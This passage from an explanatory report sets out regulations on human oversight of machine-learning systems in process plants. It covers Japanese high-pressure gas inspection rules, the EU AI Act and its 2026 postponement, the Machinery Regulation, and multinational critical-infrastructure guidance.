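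The software should log the model's inputs, output and version, what the screen displayed and what the operator did. CISA warns that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce even where regulations require one. Logs added after an accident cannot record what led to it, and reconstructing from memory what the operator saw is unreliable.

### Japanese rules on AI in inspections

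Japan has allowed AI in statutory inspections of high-pressure gas equipment since March 2021, when the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry added a clause to its notification on applying the High Pressure Gas Safety Act. Whoever carries out an inspection may use drones, robots, sensors or AI after judging that the technology provides the information needed to confirm that the equipment meets the technical standards. The clause covers petroleum complexes, general high-pressure gas, liquefied petroleum gas and refrigeration.

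The human judgement in this clause is about the method. If an inspector decided that pipe-image diagnosis provides enough information, the clause would not require anyone to look at each pipe that the component passes. It also does not set a catch rate or a class. Inspectors are asked to consult the plant-safety guideline, among others, and to work with due regard for safety. This gives the guideline a place in the legal system without making it binding.

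METI's *高圧ガス保安法第14条第１項及び第４項、第19条第１項及び第４項並びに第24条の４第１項に基づく軽微な変更の工事の取扱いについて等の一部を改正する規程* (2026) changed many parts of the same notification from 12 June 2026 but left the AI clause unchanged. An owner should still check the current consolidated text, since METI amends the notification often.

The notification is more demanding when a plant is left unattended. METI lets a refrigeration plant run unattended at night if someone checks it once a day, the compressor starts and stops automatically, and a fault both sets off an alarm and cuts the compressor's power, which stops it even if nobody hears the alarm. The rule applies only to refrigeration, but an owner who wants to end night patrols at the drum would do well to copy that arrangement.

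### European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

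These duties match much of what an assessor would ask for anyway. For the column, a stop button that freezes a dangerous steam setting would fail the last requirement, that the system halt in a safe state. But the Act sets no minimum rate at which people must catch mistakes. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak defence, since evidence shows that warnings don't prevent it. A plant could comply with Article 14 and still have operators who miss half the wrong outputs, so the owner also needs planted errors and drills.

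Most refineries and chemical works fall outside the Act's stand-alone high-risk category. Annex III of the Act is narrower than the summary by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, whose example of "critical infrastructure" sounds as if it would include these plants. The Annex covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that protects a boiler supplying a town's heating could qualify, but one that improves petrol yield would not. A refinery that sells electricity from its own power station needs to assess that unit separately.

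Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which may make borderline cases clearer. The law firm Freshfields notes that providers who decide their system is not high-risk must still register it in the EU database.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, including machinery, FEDIL gives 2 August 2028. An owner who installs a system before the duties apply would be unwise to leave oversight until later, because it is expensive to redesign a screen that doesn't show operators what they need.

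Machinery, including compressors and motor-driven agitators, falls under a separate law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which will apply to new machines from 20 January 2027. Where a machine's control system can change its own behaviour, the regulation requires that people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. It also requires records of the software's safety-related decisions to be kept for a year.

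The 2026 amendment makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* require the Commission to add health and safety requirements for such AI to the machinery rules. Until it does, a compressor manufacturer can't know exactly which oversight features it will have to build in, but Article 14 of the AI Act is a reasonable guide.

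The drum is pressure equipment, which is covered by a separate EU law that the AI Act also lists. An early-warning screen beside the existing alarm and interlock probably isn't a safety component of the drum, but an ML component that closes the feed in place of the interlock probably is, and its owner should expect the duties of a high-risk system from August 2028. Changing an ML component from advising operators to controlling the feed can therefore change its legal category as well as its avoidability class.

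### The multinational guidance

The December 2025 guidance has no legal force, but it applies to plants outside the AI Act's scope. It is written for owners of critical infrastructure whose computers control physical equipment, and it covers machine learning, large language models and agents. It recommends that owners monitor and oversee the AI, build in failsafe mechanisms, and include AI in their incident response plans.

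CISA and the other agencies also warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further errors, so safety is another reason to limit false warnings at the drum. The agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. No Japanese agency signed, so a Japanese owner who follows both documents has to reconcile them without official help.
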